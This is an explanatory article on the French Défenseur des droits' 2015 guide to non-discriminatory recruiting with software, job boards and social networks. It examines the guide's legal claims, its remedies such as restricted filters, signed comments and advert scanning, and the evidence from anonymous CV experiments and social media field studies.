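# The Défenseur des droits' 2015 guide to recruiting with digital tools without discriminating

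## Origin of the guide and the law it applied

*Recruter avec des outils numériques sans discriminer* ("Recruiting with digital tools without discriminating", 2015) is an 18-page practical guide by the Défenseur des droits, France's independent authority for defending rights and combating discrimination. The head of the institution, who in 2015 was Jacques Toubon, is also called the Défenseur des droits. The guide is for human resources staff, managers and employment intermediaries, such as temporary work agencies, recruitment firms and the public employment service. It covers recruitment software (programs that manage hiring, including job descriptions, the candidate database and correspondence), job boards (websites where employers post vacancies and candidates post profiles or apply) and social networks.

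The institution was only a few years old. Toubon told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that an organic law of 29 March 2011 had united four earlier bodies to form it, including the former equality authority, the HALDE. It investigates complaints, negotiates settlements, issues recommendations and submits observations to courts, but it cannot itself fine an employer. According to its *Bilan annuel d'activité 2014*, it submitted observations 78 times that year, and the courts agreed with it in 72% of cases. The organic law also gives it the task of promoting rights through education and prevention, and the guide is part of that work. The guide sets out the institution's reading of the law and its advice, and is not legally binding.

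Hiring discrimination was a familiar complaint by then. In a survey that the Défenseur des droits (2013) ran with the International Labour Organization, 37% of jobseekers reported having experienced it (24% more than once in their search and 13% once). Another 28% did not know whether they had, since rejected candidates rarely learn why they were turned down. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2015* records 4,846 complaints of discrimination of all kinds, 54.3% of them about employment, and acknowledges a wide gap between that number and the actual amount of discrimination.

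The stage at which discrimination occurs matters for a guide to digital tools because the early steps of hiring were the ones moving onto job boards and into candidate databases. In the Défenseur des droits' *8e Baromètre de perception des discriminations dans l'emploi* (2015), unemployed people of foreign origin named the interview with the future manager as the most critical stage. But they also reported discrimination at earlier steps, such as sending a CV, more often than jobseekers in general did. A third of them said they had experienced hiring discrimination. The Défenseur des droits' *Accès à l'emploi et discriminations liées aux origines* (2016) repeats that figure from the same survey. These are perceptions, and the two surveys are too different to compare their headline percentages.

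### The committee and the FACE study

The guide grew out of a liaison committee of employment intermediaries that the Défenseur des droits launched in September 2012. The committee met twice a year to discuss how equal treatment worked in practice. Its members included Pôle emploi, the public employment service; APEC, which helps managers and professionals find work; Prism'emploi, the federation of temporary work agencies; and À compétence égale, an association of recruiters committed to non-discrimination. On 7 October 2013 the members signed a charter on equality in recruitment.

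They also complained to the institution about what they called "paradoxical injunctions". Public policy pressed employers to hire women, older workers, young people, disabled people and residents of deprived districts, while discrimination law forbade recruiters to select on those characteristics. The intermediaries faced this conflict when drafting job advertisements, searching for candidates and introducing them to employers. The Défenseur des droits set up a working group on the problem. The same exchanges came to cover digital tools as well, and in 2014 the institution commissioned an exploratory study of the discrimination risks in recruitment software, job boards and social networks.

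The Fondation FACE, a foundation that works with companies against social exclusion, carried out the study. It examined the use of information technology to select candidates for low-skilled jobs, a narrower subject than the guide's title suggests. In the guide, the Défenseur des droits credits the study with most of the findings, recommendations and examples of good practice. The guide therefore often discusses candidates with few qualifications, who had to use tools that developers had mostly designed to recruit managers.

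The quality of the study's evidence is hard to judge. The guide gives the study's title and year, but not its method, its sample, the number of interviews or the software that the researchers examined. It also gives no figures on how often recruiters misuse filters or comment fields. The Défenseur des droits mentioned the study in one sentence of its 2014 activity report and left it out of that report's summaries of completed research. An exploratory study like this one can show that a risk exists and how it arises, but the guide's descriptions of risk do not establish how common any practice was in French hiring.

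Clémence Levesque of the Défenseur des droits drafted the guide, her colleagues Sarah Benichou and Slimane Laoufi reviewed it, and Pauline Malaguti and Bérengère Pessaque contributed for FACE. Three outside groups then read it: the members of the liaison committee, the human resources directors' association ANDRH, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL's review makes the passages on personal data more credible. The committee members knew what recruiters could realistically do, but two of them, Pôle emploi and À compétence égale, also supplied examples of good practice, and the guide includes no independent measurement of whether those practices reduced discrimination.

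The printer's proof of the guide is dated 13 November 2015, the day it was approved for printing, so the guide may have been released later. The text was drafted earlier, since one footnote announces a new CNIL decision on recruitment data for autumn 2015. The Défenseur des droits annual report for 2015 lists the guide among the institution's work for that year. A text on discriminatory bias in algorithms by the Défenseur des droits (2022) also dates the guide to 2015 and refers to a copy on the institution's website, under the same file number as the proof.

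### Three bodies of law

The guide's two-page legal chapter draws only on rules that were already in force. It argues that digital recruitment needs no special law because a search filter is a way of selecting people, and the ordinary rules on selection apply to it.

Articles L.1221-6 to L.1221-9 of the Labour Code protect candidates' privacy by limiting what recruiters may ask and how they may find it out. Recruiters may request only information directly linked to the job. *Recruter sans discriminer* (Douat and Hosdain, 2025) quotes two of these articles. Under article L.1221-8, employers must tell candidates in advance which recruitment methods and techniques they use, keep the results confidential, and choose methods relevant to the purpose. Article L.1221-7 allows firms with 50 or more employees to examine written applications anonymously. Article L.1221-9 forbids collecting personal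 information through a device that the candidate does not know about. The duty to disclose methods plausibly covers automated sorting as well as personality tests, though the guide does not specify how much candidates should be told about a filter.

The second body of law is the ban on discrimination, in article L.1132-1 of the Labour Code and articles 225-1 and following of the Penal Code. Recruiters may not search for or select candidates on a prohibited criterion such as origin, sex, age, disability or place of residence. The Défenseur des droits expressly applies this ban to the settings of recruitment software and the search filters of job boards. The exceptions are narrow. For instance, an employer may collect a candidate's age when the law reserves a type of subsidised contract for an age group. This partly addresses the intermediaries' complaint about contradictory orders, but only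 where a statute defines the target group.

Parliament added place of residence to the list of prohibited criteria in February 2014 to protect people from deprived districts. The Défenseur des droits notes that discrimination based on origin already affected them heavily. A postcode looks neutral, but it can correlate with a prohibited criterion such as origin and so act as a proxy for it. Because Parliament banned selection on residence itself, claimants did not have to prove the link to origin.

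The third law is the data protection law of 6 January 1978, whose subject is now largely governed by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It required personal data in a file to be relevant, adequate and not excessive for the purpose. In the guide, the Défenseur des droits extends this requirement to free-text fields, where recruiters can write anything, such as comments after an interview. Candidates could see and correct their data and object to its presence in a file, and whoever kept the file had to inform them of those rights. A recruiter can break this law without discriminating, by recording irrelevant information.

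### Direct and indirect discrimination

The guide defines discrimination as treating a candidate differently on the basis of a prohibited criterion. This covers only direct discrimination, one of two forms defined in the law of 27 May 2008, which brought several EU directives into French law. Under that law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a prohibited criterion. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

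A single rule can discriminate both directly and indirectly. When a shop accepted cheques only from banks in metropolitan France, the Défenseur des droits classified its refusal of other cheques as direct discrimination based on place of residence and as indirect discrimination, based on origin, against people from the overseas territories. A recruiter who filters out certain postcodes is in much the same position.

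The term "indirect discrimination" appears only near the end of the guide, where the Défenseur des droits warns that people with little training in digital tools use them less and so lose chances of work. Other passages describe practices that could qualify, such as filtering for diplomas that few applicants for low-skilled jobs hold, but the guide provides no test for deciding whether they do. A recruiter who relied on the legal chapter alone might remove every filter for sex and age and still overlook a neutral requirement with an unequal effect.

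### Who has to prove what

Rejected candidates seldom have the evidence they need to prove discrimination. The 2008 law therefore divides the burden of proof, and the Labour Code does the same for employment disputes. The claimant first presents facts that allow a court to presume discrimination. If these facts suffice, the employer must prove that objective reasons unrelated to discrimination justified the decision. The judge may order further inquiries before deciding. In criminal courts, however, the prosecution must prove the offence, including intent.

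Even though the burden of proof is divided, many claimants fail at the first step. The Défenseur des droits admitted in its 2015 report that its investigations into refusals to hire, especially over origin, had produced unsatisfactory results. Its staff reviewed more than 1,500 files and selected 600 for closer study. Investigations tended to succeed when the complainant had run a test, for example by sending a second application, and the employer had given contradictory answers. They also tended to succeed when investigators could compare the rejected application with others and access traces of the selection process. The institution therefore worked with the CNIL in 2015 to have recruitment records kept for five years, the limitation period for discrimination claims in employment.

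Given these difficulties, the guide demands that hiring be objective, traceable and transparent. Hiring is traceable if someone can later reconstruct who selected or rejected a candidate, when, and on what criteria.

### Two claims tested

The legal chapter begins by warning that users of a digital tool are legally responsible for how they use it, even when an outside supplier designed it. This is correct for civil liability towards candidates, because the Labour Code prohibits discriminatory treatment whatever tool the recruiter uses. The Court of Justice of the European Union had also rejected the excuse that someone else's rule dictated the decision. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre turned down a pregnant applicant, whom its selection committee had judged the most suitable, because its insurer would not reimburse the cost of her maternity leave. The Court found direct discrimination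 and ruled that national law could not make the employer's liability depend on fault.

A recruiter who did not know about a discriminatory setting may lack the intent required for a criminal conviction. The recruiter's responsibility for using the software also does not settle what the supplier owes. The Défenseur des droits advises buyers to write their legal obligations into the software specification, which may give them a claim against the supplier but no defence against a rejected candidate. The guide does not explain how liability is divided when an intermediary runs the search and an employer makes the final choice, a common arrangement among its intended readers.

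The second claim overstates the law. According to the Défenseur des droits, a recruitment system that lacks transparency gives rise to a presumption of discrimination, and the recruiter must then prove that the practice is not discriminatory. The guide cites no authority for this, but the wording closely resembles the Court of Justice's ruling on pay in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish company had added individual supplements to basic wages, and employees could not tell how it had calculated them. The Court shifted the burden of proof to the employer on two conditions: the pay system totally lacked transparency, and the claimant had shown, across a relatively large number of employees, that women earned less on average than men. The guide omits the second condition.

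*Meister* (2012) is more relevant because it concerned hiring. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for a post with a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. It would not tell her whether it had hired someone else or on what criteria. The Court held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that the company's refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts from which a national court might presume discrimination. Other such facts could include that her qualifications undisputedly matched the post and that the company never interviewed her.

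Opacity is thus evidence for a court to weigh, and a candidate will normally need something more. The Défenseur des droits' own 1,500 files support this, since far fewer of those complaints should have stalled if an opaque process were enough to shift the burden of proof. In its next general guide, *Pour un recrutement sans discrimination* (2019), the institution wrote more cautiously that opaque and informal procedures can amount to discriminatory practices. The 2015 guide's practical advice still holds, because once a claimant has established a presumption by other means, an employer with no record of why it rejected someone will struggle to rebut it.

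### How the guide is arranged

After the legal chapter, the recommendations fall into two parts. The first covers the design and configuration of tools, with separate chapters on recruitment software and job boards, and is mainly for those who commission, build or set up a system. The second covers the use of the tools, through internal procedures and checks, training for recruiters, and support for candidates. Each chapter describes the risks and then makes recommendations, in most cases with examples of good practice from companies, associations or public bodies. The foreword mentions big data as a way to find the profiles that best fit a company's needs, but the recommendations deal with filters, keyword searches, free-text fields and the personal data that recruiters can see, and include no advice on software that scores or ranks candidates.

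## Recruitment software: search filters, comments and audits

The guide's first recommendations concern recruitment software. The Défenseur des droits mainly criticises the default configuration. Unless the buyer asks otherwise, suppliers deliver the software with largely open settings, so recruiters can collect any kind of data and search it by keyword, whether or not it is relevant to the job or to that stage of hiring. Users also get no help with understanding or restricting the settings.

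A recruiter can discriminate using ordinary features of recruitment software. If the application form has a field for date of birth, the recruiter can sort candidates by age. If a CV mentions a trade union post, a keyword search will find it. If a colleague typed "two young children" in the comment box after an interview, the remark stays in the file and can turn up when someone else searches the database to fill a different job.

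According to the guide, recruiters nonetheless tended to regard the software as a guarantee of objective hiring and felt legally secure because they were using a digital tool. The software can look fair because it applies the same criterion to every file, but the recruiter chooses that criterion and remains liable for the choice. A filter for people under 45, for example, rejects everyone aged 45 or over because of their age. In its 2019 guide, the Défenseur des droits gives the maximum criminal fine as 45,000 euros for an individual and 225,000 euros for a company. It also cites a bank that had to pay 15,000 euros to a candidate it had rejected because of age.

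The Défenseur des droits wanted employers to use software when hiring for low-skilled jobs too, provided it suited those jobs. Such hiring sometimes still relied on paper CVs and on candidates who turned up in person, which left little trace of who had been rejected or why.

### Specifications and restricted filters

The first remedy is to write the buyer's legal obligations into the software specification before the purchase. The guide offers no model clauses, and a general promise to comply with the law would add little. A specification would do more if it required, for instance, that the date-of-birth field be off by default and that the program log every search. A large company can negotiate such terms, but a small one that subscribes to a standard product can probably only compare suppliers and adjust the settings they offer.

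In October 2026, former employees of a start-up in Alsace accused it of using AI to develop recruitment software that excluded women, older people and people of African origin, according to *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026), an AFP story on Boursorama. The company denies the accusation.

The second remedy is for the employer to start with few filters and open others only for a specific need. Someone then has to give a reason before recruiters can sort candidates by a new characteristic. The guide does not specify who should approve new filters, and the rule achieves little if recruiters can switch them on themselves.

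The guide gives the example of a filter for sex. Employers may expressly reserve only three occupations for women or for men (fashion model, artist's model and actor), so filtering candidates by sex is unlawful for any other job. The guide also warns that a workplace equality plan does not permit human resources managers to search only for women, because such a search rejects every man without considering his qualifications.

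The 2019 guide explains that French law allows temporary measures to correct an imbalance in the company, within a negotiated agreement or an action plan. An employer with such measures in place may draw up a shortlist that is at least half women, or interview every qualified woman. In the final choice, it may prefer a woman to a man of equal competence, as long as no other criterion separates them and the preference is not automatic. An employer without such measures may only widen its search for candidates, for example through women's professional networks.

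These rules complicate the advice on filters. A recruiter cannot make a shortlist half women without knowing which candidates are women, so deleting the field for sex would block a lawful measure. One solution would be to select on skills first and show candidates' sex only to the person who composes the shortlist under the plan. The 2015 guide does not discuss this.

Filtering by postcode requires similar care. The 2019 guide describes a Paris company that discards CVs from Seine-Saint-Denis, a department just outside the city, because one former employee was often late. The Défenseur des droits treats this as discrimination based on place of residence. An employer can consider distance in exceptional cases, such as an on-call job where staff must reach the site quickly, but it must state the constraint in the advertisement. It should also check whether a candidate could move or make other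 arrangements before rejecting them. The institution added that some digital tools still let recruiters select by address, four years after its first guide.

### Blocked words, warnings and signed comments

A short list of filters is not enough when recruiters can type freely, so the guide suggests technical limits on searching and sorting: an information window, a list of forbidden filters or keywords, or keywords that trigger a warning about the legal risk. Blocking a word stops the user, which suits terms that have no legitimate use in hiring. A warning lets the user continue after reading it, so it is better for the many words that depend on context. "French", for example, may refer to a nationality, which recruiters may not select on, or to a language that the job requires. However, users can learn to click through warnings.

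The guide's main example is Randstad, a large temporary work company. Its software displayed automatic reminders of discrimination law when staff could make a discriminatory choice, such as when they searched on several criteria or wrote a comment. Randstad also restricted the free-text fields. It gave staff a reference document on how to word comments, and the software blocked certain words and added the date and the writer's staff number to each comment.

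The staff number may be the most useful of these because it does not depend on anyone having predicted the offensive word. The company can use it to identify whom to question about a remark, and employees who know they can be traced have a reason to write carefully. The guide gives no measured results, such as how often the warnings appeared, whether recruiters changed their searches after seeing them, or whether the mix of candidates sent to employers changed. Randstad may have had such figures, but without them readers of the guide cannot tell whether the system worked.

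The obvious way to get round a list of blocked words is to use a code. Between 1997 and 2001, a Paris agency of Adecco, another temporary work company, marked the files of workers of colour with the code "PR4" at its Montparnasse office. In March 2024 the Paris criminal court fined Adecco 50,000 euros for discrimination and for keeping the racial files, and gave two former managers of the agency suspended prison sentences. A list of blocked words would include "PR4" only if the person who wrote it already knew the code. An auditor would be more likely to find it, by asking why an unexplained label recurred in so many files.

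Ordinary words typed into a search box can also lead to indirect discrimination without setting off a warning. In one case in the 2019 guide, a company looks for people to do stocktaking, "preferably students". Being a student is not a prohibited criterion, but most students are under 30, so the Défenseur des droits considers the preference indirect age discrimination. It gives a similar warning about requiring a degree from a *grande école*, one of France's selective higher education institutions, where there are fewer women, disabled people and people perceived as Arab or Black.

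### Filtering on skills

The guide's second company example is an unnamed home-help firm that switched from searching for candidates by personal data to searching by skills. The firm drew up its own list of about a hundred skills and built each job profile from a series of them, assessed on a scale. Recruiters then filtered the candidates in the database on those skills. The Défenseur des droits expected this to reduce the risk of discrimination and improve the employer's chances of finding the best person for the job. As with Randstad, the guide reports no results.

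The method's weak point is the assessment. Home help requires patience and the ability to listen, and a recruiter's stereotypes can influence a score for patience as easily as they can influence a comment. The 2015 guide does not explain who assessed the firm's candidates or how. The Défenseur des droits came closer to addressing this problem in 2019, when it advised employers to define behavioural skills precisely and to assess them with rigorous, scientifically validated methods.

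In an invented example, a company has 200 applicants for a warehouse job, 130 men and 70 women. One recruiter uses open filters to keep only men under 45 who live outside certain postcodes, which removes all 70 women. Another recruiter starts from the full list and searches for the skills and availability in the job description.

| Search (invented figures) | Men left | Women left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
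| All applicants | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| **Open filters** | | | |
| Men only | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Under 45 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Outside certain postcodes | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Skills filters** | | | |
| Warehouse experience, can start at 5 a.m. | 88 | 42 | 130 |
| Forklift certificate | 68 | 22 | 90 |

The first search removes 140 people for reasons unrelated to the job. Suppose 32 of the 60 remaining men meet the job's requirements. Since 90 of the original applicants meet them, the recruiter has lost 58 qualified people and still has 28 unqualified ones to screen out.

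The two searches also leave different records. If the software does not log searches, the first leaves a list of 60 names and a batch of rejection letters, and the company cannot explain why it rejected any particular woman. If the software does log them, the record shows the three filters, the user and the date, which is strong evidence against the company. After the second search, the company can show each rejected applicant which requirement they did not meet.

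The skills search could still be challenged. Requiring a forklift certificate removes 20 of the 88 remaining men and 20 of the 42 remaining women. If the person hired must drive a forklift from the first day, the company can probably justify the requirement. If it trains new staff to drive one in their first week anyway, the filter puts women at a disadvantage for no good reason and could amount to indirect discrimination. The guide encourages employers to filter on skills but does not advise them to check which candidates the filter removes.

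Skills filters can also reject people who have the skill but describe it differently. In *Discriminations algorithmiques*, a written question to the labour minister, the deputy Viry claims that automated sorting discards qualified candidates because their CVs lack the exact keywords or the expected format, and that older people and career changers suffer most. This is a politician's claim, not a measurement, but any keyword search could plausibly fail this way. The home-help firm's approach should be less exposed to the problem, since its recruiters searched on assessed skills rather than the wording of CVs.

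### Data protection staff and written procedures

In the guide, the Défenseur des droits also asks employers to involve the data protection correspondent (CIL) in choosing the supplier and configuring the software. The CIL oversaw an organisation's compliance with French data law before the GDPR created the data protection officer. Many companies had no CIL, so the Défenseur des droits recommended that all companies have one and that small and medium-sized firms share one.

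A CIL was well placed to ask why a form required a date of birth or why a comment box existed. But a data protection review could miss discrimination. In the warehouse example, the forklift certificate is relevant to the job, so a reviewer concerned only with data protection would have no reason to object to it. Someone also has to check how the filter affects women.

Settings cannot cover every situation, so the guide recommends a written internal procedure. The procedure should forbid recruiters from sorting candidates by sex, age, appearance in a photograph, disability, family situation, nationality or place of residence, even when candidates have volunteered the information. It should also forbid discriminatory remarks in interview reports and other comments. *Comment sélectionner une candidature sans discriminer*, a 2023 advice sheet from the recruiters' association À Compétence Égale,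 recommends that employers also draw up a grid of selection criteria before anyone starts sorting CVs. This gives recruiters less room to invent a requirement after seeing who has applied.

### Audits and training

Employers should then check that practice follows the procedure. The guide offers little detail on how to do this beyond the example of Randstad, which audited its use of recruitment software and passed the results to an anti-discrimination committee. It does not mention how often Randstad ran these audits, what it found or how the committee responded. Such an audit can detect a forbidden filter or an improper comment. To detect a neutral filter with an unequal effect, auditors would have to compare the candidates who pass it with those who do not.

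The last remedy is training in non-discrimination, which the Défenseur des droits wanted to cover digital tools and to reach managers as well as human resources staff. A law of 27 January 2017 requires companies with at least 300 employees and all specialist recruitment firms to train their recruiters in non-discrimination at least once every five years. The Labour Code article, as reproduced by the publisher Gereso, applies this duty to employees "responsible for recruitment", so it may not cover a line manager who occasionally chooses between candidates. The article also does not require the course to cover software. Desbarats, a legal scholar, points out that the duty does not apply when AI recruitment software makes the selection.

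Evidence that training changes hiring is thin. The Adecco Group (2023) found in a survey that 42% of people trained to recruit without discriminating had witnessed discrimination, against 15% of those without training. The company attributes this gap to training, which it says helps people to recognise discrimination. But employers are likely to train the staff who recruit most, and those staff have more opportunities to witness it. In the same survey, 90% of the trained group said they knew how to deal with discrimination, against 77% of the others. The survey relied on what people said about themselves and did not examine whom they hired.

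Randstad's later experience is more informative because someone tested what its staff did. Randstad's *Plan de vigilance* (2026), a risk report that French law requires large companies to produce each year, describes a module on non-discriminatory recruitment that has been compulsory for all new employees since 2018. In 2021 the anti-racism association SOS Racisme tested temporary work agencies for discrimination, and Randstad made commitments to the government as a result. Randstad also runs "mystery calls", in which an outside firm telephones its agencies posing as a client. In 2025 the firm called 394 randomly chosen agencies, and a few still failed. The plan does not give the number or describe the failures, and Randstad both commissioned the calls and reported the results.

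The calls test how employees respond to discriminatory requests from clients, which the guide's software safeguards do not cover. Randstad lists discrimination at the request of client companies among its main risks, and considers apprentices and interns the most exposed because they answer the telephone with the least training. A client who asks for "no one from that neighbourhood" over the telephone triggers no warning message. If the employee agrees and then picks suitable names by eye, the search history will look normal.

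## Job boards, social networks and candidates' data

An employer can configure its own recruitment software, but a job board's owner decides which details candidates enter and how recruiters search them. According to the Défenseur des droits, designers had built few safeguards into these sites. Profiles generally showed a candidate's sex, age, address, photograph, nationality, surname, family situation and any disability. Candidates could add more in free-text fields, with no warning about how recruiters might use it. Recruiters could combine keywords without limit, for example to search for single men under 30 in one postcode.

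Sites also did little to check employers' adverts, especially general classified sites. The guide recommends fewer free-text fields and clear information for employers and candidates about discrimination and data protection law. Employers would see a reminder of the law when they opened a company account and each time they posted an advert.

### Diploma filters and low-skilled jobs

The guide argues that most job boards were designed to recruit managers, for whom a diploma is a reasonable first filter. Employers later used the same sites for every kind of job, but the filters didn't change. A diploma filter is little help for a cleaning or warehouse job, because many applicants have no diploma and the work does not require one. The recruiter may still have 150 profiles to cut down and, if the site offers no filter suited to the job, can only sort them by personal details such as age and sex.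 People with few qualifications can therefore face more discrimination on these sites than graduates do, even if the recruiters are no more prejudiced.

The Défenseur des droits presents the last step as likely but gives no data on what recruiters searched for. A site's owner could test it by checking the search logs to see whether recruiters filter on age or sex more often for low-skilled jobs than for managerial ones. The step also depends on the site having no other useful filter. A recruiter who can search for a driving licence, weekend availability or two years' kitchen experience has less reason to filter by age.

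The remedy is to give sites filters that show what low-skilled candidates can do. The guide's example is My Fair Job, a recruitment site that started from candidates' skills and employers' needs rather than occupations, so diplomas counted for less in the sorting. The guide does not report how many people found work through it, or who they were. Skills filters on a job board may also be less reliable than the home-help firm's, because the firm assessed its candidates. If candidates describe their own skills, the filter favours people who are good at filling in profiles.

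### Scanning adverts for unlawful wording

The Défenseur des droits also wanted job boards to check the legality of every advert, with software to help. Job boards have their own reason to do so, since the publisher of a discriminatory advert is as liable as the employer who wrote it, according to *Cadre juridique*, a legal note by Apec, the agency for managers' jobs.

Pôle emploi had hired a contractor whose software compared each advert with a list of forbidden words and a list of alert words. The guide does not give examples, but *Diversifier ses recrutements sans discriminer*, an advice sheet from the Défenseur des droits on writing adverts, lists wording that such a scan should catch: "saleswoman wanted", "no children", "of French nationality", "aged 25 to 35". Whether such wording is discriminatory can depend on context. An advert for an apprenticeship may lawfully state an age limit,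 and the word *homme* (man) appears both in "site foreman, male" and in "man/woman", the standard formula that opens a job to everyone. The word lists belonged to the contractor, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the scan would miss. It would probably have missed "preferably students", the indirectly discriminatory preference in the 2019 guide.

Evidence of how well the scan worked is scarce, and most of it concerns unlawful adverts of every kind. The CGT, a trade union confederation, judged 76% of some 1,900 Pôle emploi adverts illegal, mostly for faults in the contract or pay, according to a parliamentary document from the Assemblée nationale. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the labour ministry cited a study of 4,973 adverts in 2021 and said the problem was far smaller. Neither count measures how many discriminatory adverts the scan stopped or let through.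 The ministry also described a second text-analysis program, which looked for words and spelling mistakes typical of fraudulent adverts.

The dispute showed that checking employers' own submissions does not catch adverts, including discriminatory ones, that Pôle emploi republishes from partner sites. Opposition deputies claimed, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, that nearly 90% of the illegal adverts came from these sites. On 29 September 2023 deputies voted unanimously for a check on the adverts, but a joint committee of the two houses removed it, as the deputy Hadrien Clouet complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Contrôle de la qualité des offres d'emploi déposées à Pôle emploi*.

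Other organisations have adopted the same technique. Apec scans adverts for forbidden words and contacts the employer if it finds an advert unlawful. À compétence égale's *Plaquette de présentation* (2026) advertises an online analyser that lets employers test a draft advert anonymously before publishing it.

### Where candidates live and where they will work

The Défenseur des droits recommends that job boards filter candidates by the area where they are willing to work. Employers have a legitimate interest in whether a candidate can get to work, but a postcode filter is a poor way to find out. For example, a sales assistant may live in Saint-Denis, just north of Paris, and be willing to work anywhere in the city. A Paris shop would miss her profile if it filtered by home address, but would find it using the recommended filter.

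In the 2019 guide's "Mauvaise adresse" ("Bad address") case, a Paris company hiring a sales representative through a job board discards CVs from Seine-Saint-Denis. The Défenseur des droits went further there than in 2015, stating that recruiters should in principle disregard distance and travel time as well as the address. Even where a public subsidy rewards hiring from certain districts, an employer may use residence to widen its search but not to exclude everyone else. The CNIL's *Guide Recrutement* (2023) is stricter still and treats even asking candidates where they live as unlawful unless the job involves on-call duty.

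These later positions affect how a site should build the mobility filter. If the site draws a circle around the candidate's home, it still needs the address, and distance still decides who appears in the results. If candidates choose the towns where they would work, the site doesn't need the address, but people who have no car or who collect children from school may still choose fewer towns. Filtering on mobility is relevant for a job with fixed premises, but demanding nationwide mobility when the job doesn't need it could indirectly disadvantage women. The 2015 guide does not discuss this.

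### Anonymous applications

The Défenseur des droits' guide recommends systematic anonymity for candidates on job boards, as part of a consistent policy for handling adverts and applications. If anonymity is optional, employers may suspect that anonymous candidates have something to hide. If it is partial, the site may remove a candidate's name from the profile but leave it on the attached CV.

France had already tested anonymous CVs. A 2006 law made them compulsory in companies with more than 50 employees, but the government never issued the decree needed to apply it. Pôle emploi instead ran an experiment with about 1,000 establishments in eight departments from November 2009 to November 2010. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated it in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (2011). For each vacancy, a Pôle emploi adviser selected suitable candidates, and a random draw determined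 whether the employer received their CVs with or without the block of personal details (name, address, date of birth). The adviser arranged the interviews for anonymous candidates, so employers learned their identities only at the interview.

The researchers compared candidates from immigrant backgrounds or deprived districts with all the others. They also looked at whether recruiters favoured people like themselves.

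| Chance of success | CV with name | Anonymous CV |
|---|---|---|
| **Interview, all recruiters** | | |
| Immigrant background or deprived district | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| **Interview, male recruiters** | | |
| Women | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
| Men | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |
| **Job, male recruiters** | | |
| Women | 1 in 167 | 1 in 17 |
| Men | 1 in 34 | 1 in 59 |

Anonymity helped women when the recruiter was a man, and the benefit lasted through to hiring. With female recruiters the effect was reversed but weaker, so women gained nothing on average. Anonymity hurt candidates from immigrant backgrounds or deprived districts, contrary to what the law's supporters had hoped. The gap in interview rates between them and other candidates grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and the hiring gap widened by 3.7 points, according to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*,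 a summary by J-PAL, the three economists' research network. Employers filled their vacancies as often and as quickly with anonymous CVs, although Pôle emploi bore part of the cost.

One reason for the result is that employers could choose whether to take part. Of those invited, 62% accepted. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France* reports that, when CVs included names, participating firms were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that had declined. Anonymity prevented the participating firms from favouring these candidates. It also hid the context of a CV. An employer who sees that a candidate lives in a deprived district may attribute a gap in employment to a difficult local job market, but on an anonymous CV the gap just looks bad. In 2011 the researchers doubted that the selection of firms fully explained the result. Their published article,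 *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015), gives both reasons.

In its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 30696*, published in January 2014, the government accepted that compulsory anonymous CVs would be counterproductive, though it thought they might help in some cases. It abandoned the compulsory scheme in 2015, the same year the Défenseur des droits recommended systematic anonymity on job boards. The guide does not mention the anonymous CV experiment, although Pôle emploi, which ran it, and À compétence égale, which took part, both belonged to the committee that reviewed the guide. À compétence égale had called the anonymous CV useful but insufficient, according to MyRHline's *Alain Gavand, président d'A Compétence Egale, commente les résultats de l'étude*.

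The experiment weakens the advice but does not refute it, because it measured what happens when relatively well-disposed employers volunteer for anonymity. A job board that anonymised every application would also affect the employers anonymity is meant to restrain, those who discriminate against minority candidates. A pilot by the City of Helsinki came closer to this, because the city imposed anonymous hiring for certain job titles. Kanninen and Kiviholma, in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, found that it increased the hiring of applicants with foreign names and had no effect on how long recruits stayed or what they earned. Once anonymous hiring became optional, managers selected themselves into it, which may explain why the French results were different. But Helsinki is a single public employer, so its result may not apply to private companies that recruit through a website.

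A single job board also cannot make anonymity systematic across the market. In the French sample, two in three hires came through channels other than Pôle emploi, and an employer who dislikes anonymous profiles can advertise elsewhere. Gaps in a CV would also remain a problem, though a site could reduce it by letting candidates explain a gap in a short structured field or by showing skills before dates. The guide suggests neither, and its advice would have been stronger had it asked sites to measure who received interviews before and after the change. In 2019 the Défenseur des droits still listed anonymity as one of several ways to reduce bias, along with interview grids and work-sample tests.

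### Checking candidates on social networks

Recruiters can also use a candidate's name to look them up. In the guide, the Défenseur des droits said that checking candidates' profiles on personal social networks was very widespread, and that it was forbidden. It considered candidates for low-skilled jobs particularly exposed. Recruiters seldom used professional networks such as LinkedIn to fill those jobs and often used personal ones such as Facebook, where candidates had not expected an employer to read their posts.

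A field experiment provides good evidence that such checks affected hiring. For *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?*, Manant, Pajak and Soulié (2017) invented two applicants for accounting jobs in the Paris area and gave them equivalent CVs and cover letters. Only their Facebook profiles signalled a difference in origin, by showing that one applicant came from Marrakech and spoke Arabic. Between March and September 2012, the researchers sent 462 applications, one per vacancy. The applicant with the typically French profile had a callback rate of 21.3%, while the other's was 13.4%, or 37% lower.

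Swapping in other names gave similar results. In December 2012, Facebook moved the list of languages to a secondary tab, and the gap shrank sharply. This change makes the gap hard to explain by anything but the profiles, and suggests that many recruiters looked only at the first page. The experiment covered only one skilled occupation, so it does not confirm the guide's claim that low-skilled candidates were more exposed.

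The guide's example of good practice is À compétence égale's charter on social networks, privacy and recruitment. Its signatories promise to select candidates only on qualifications and skills and to exclude anything personal or private. Recruiters who have already seen a photograph or a religious post may find this promise hard to keep, and outsiders can't easily check whether they kept it.

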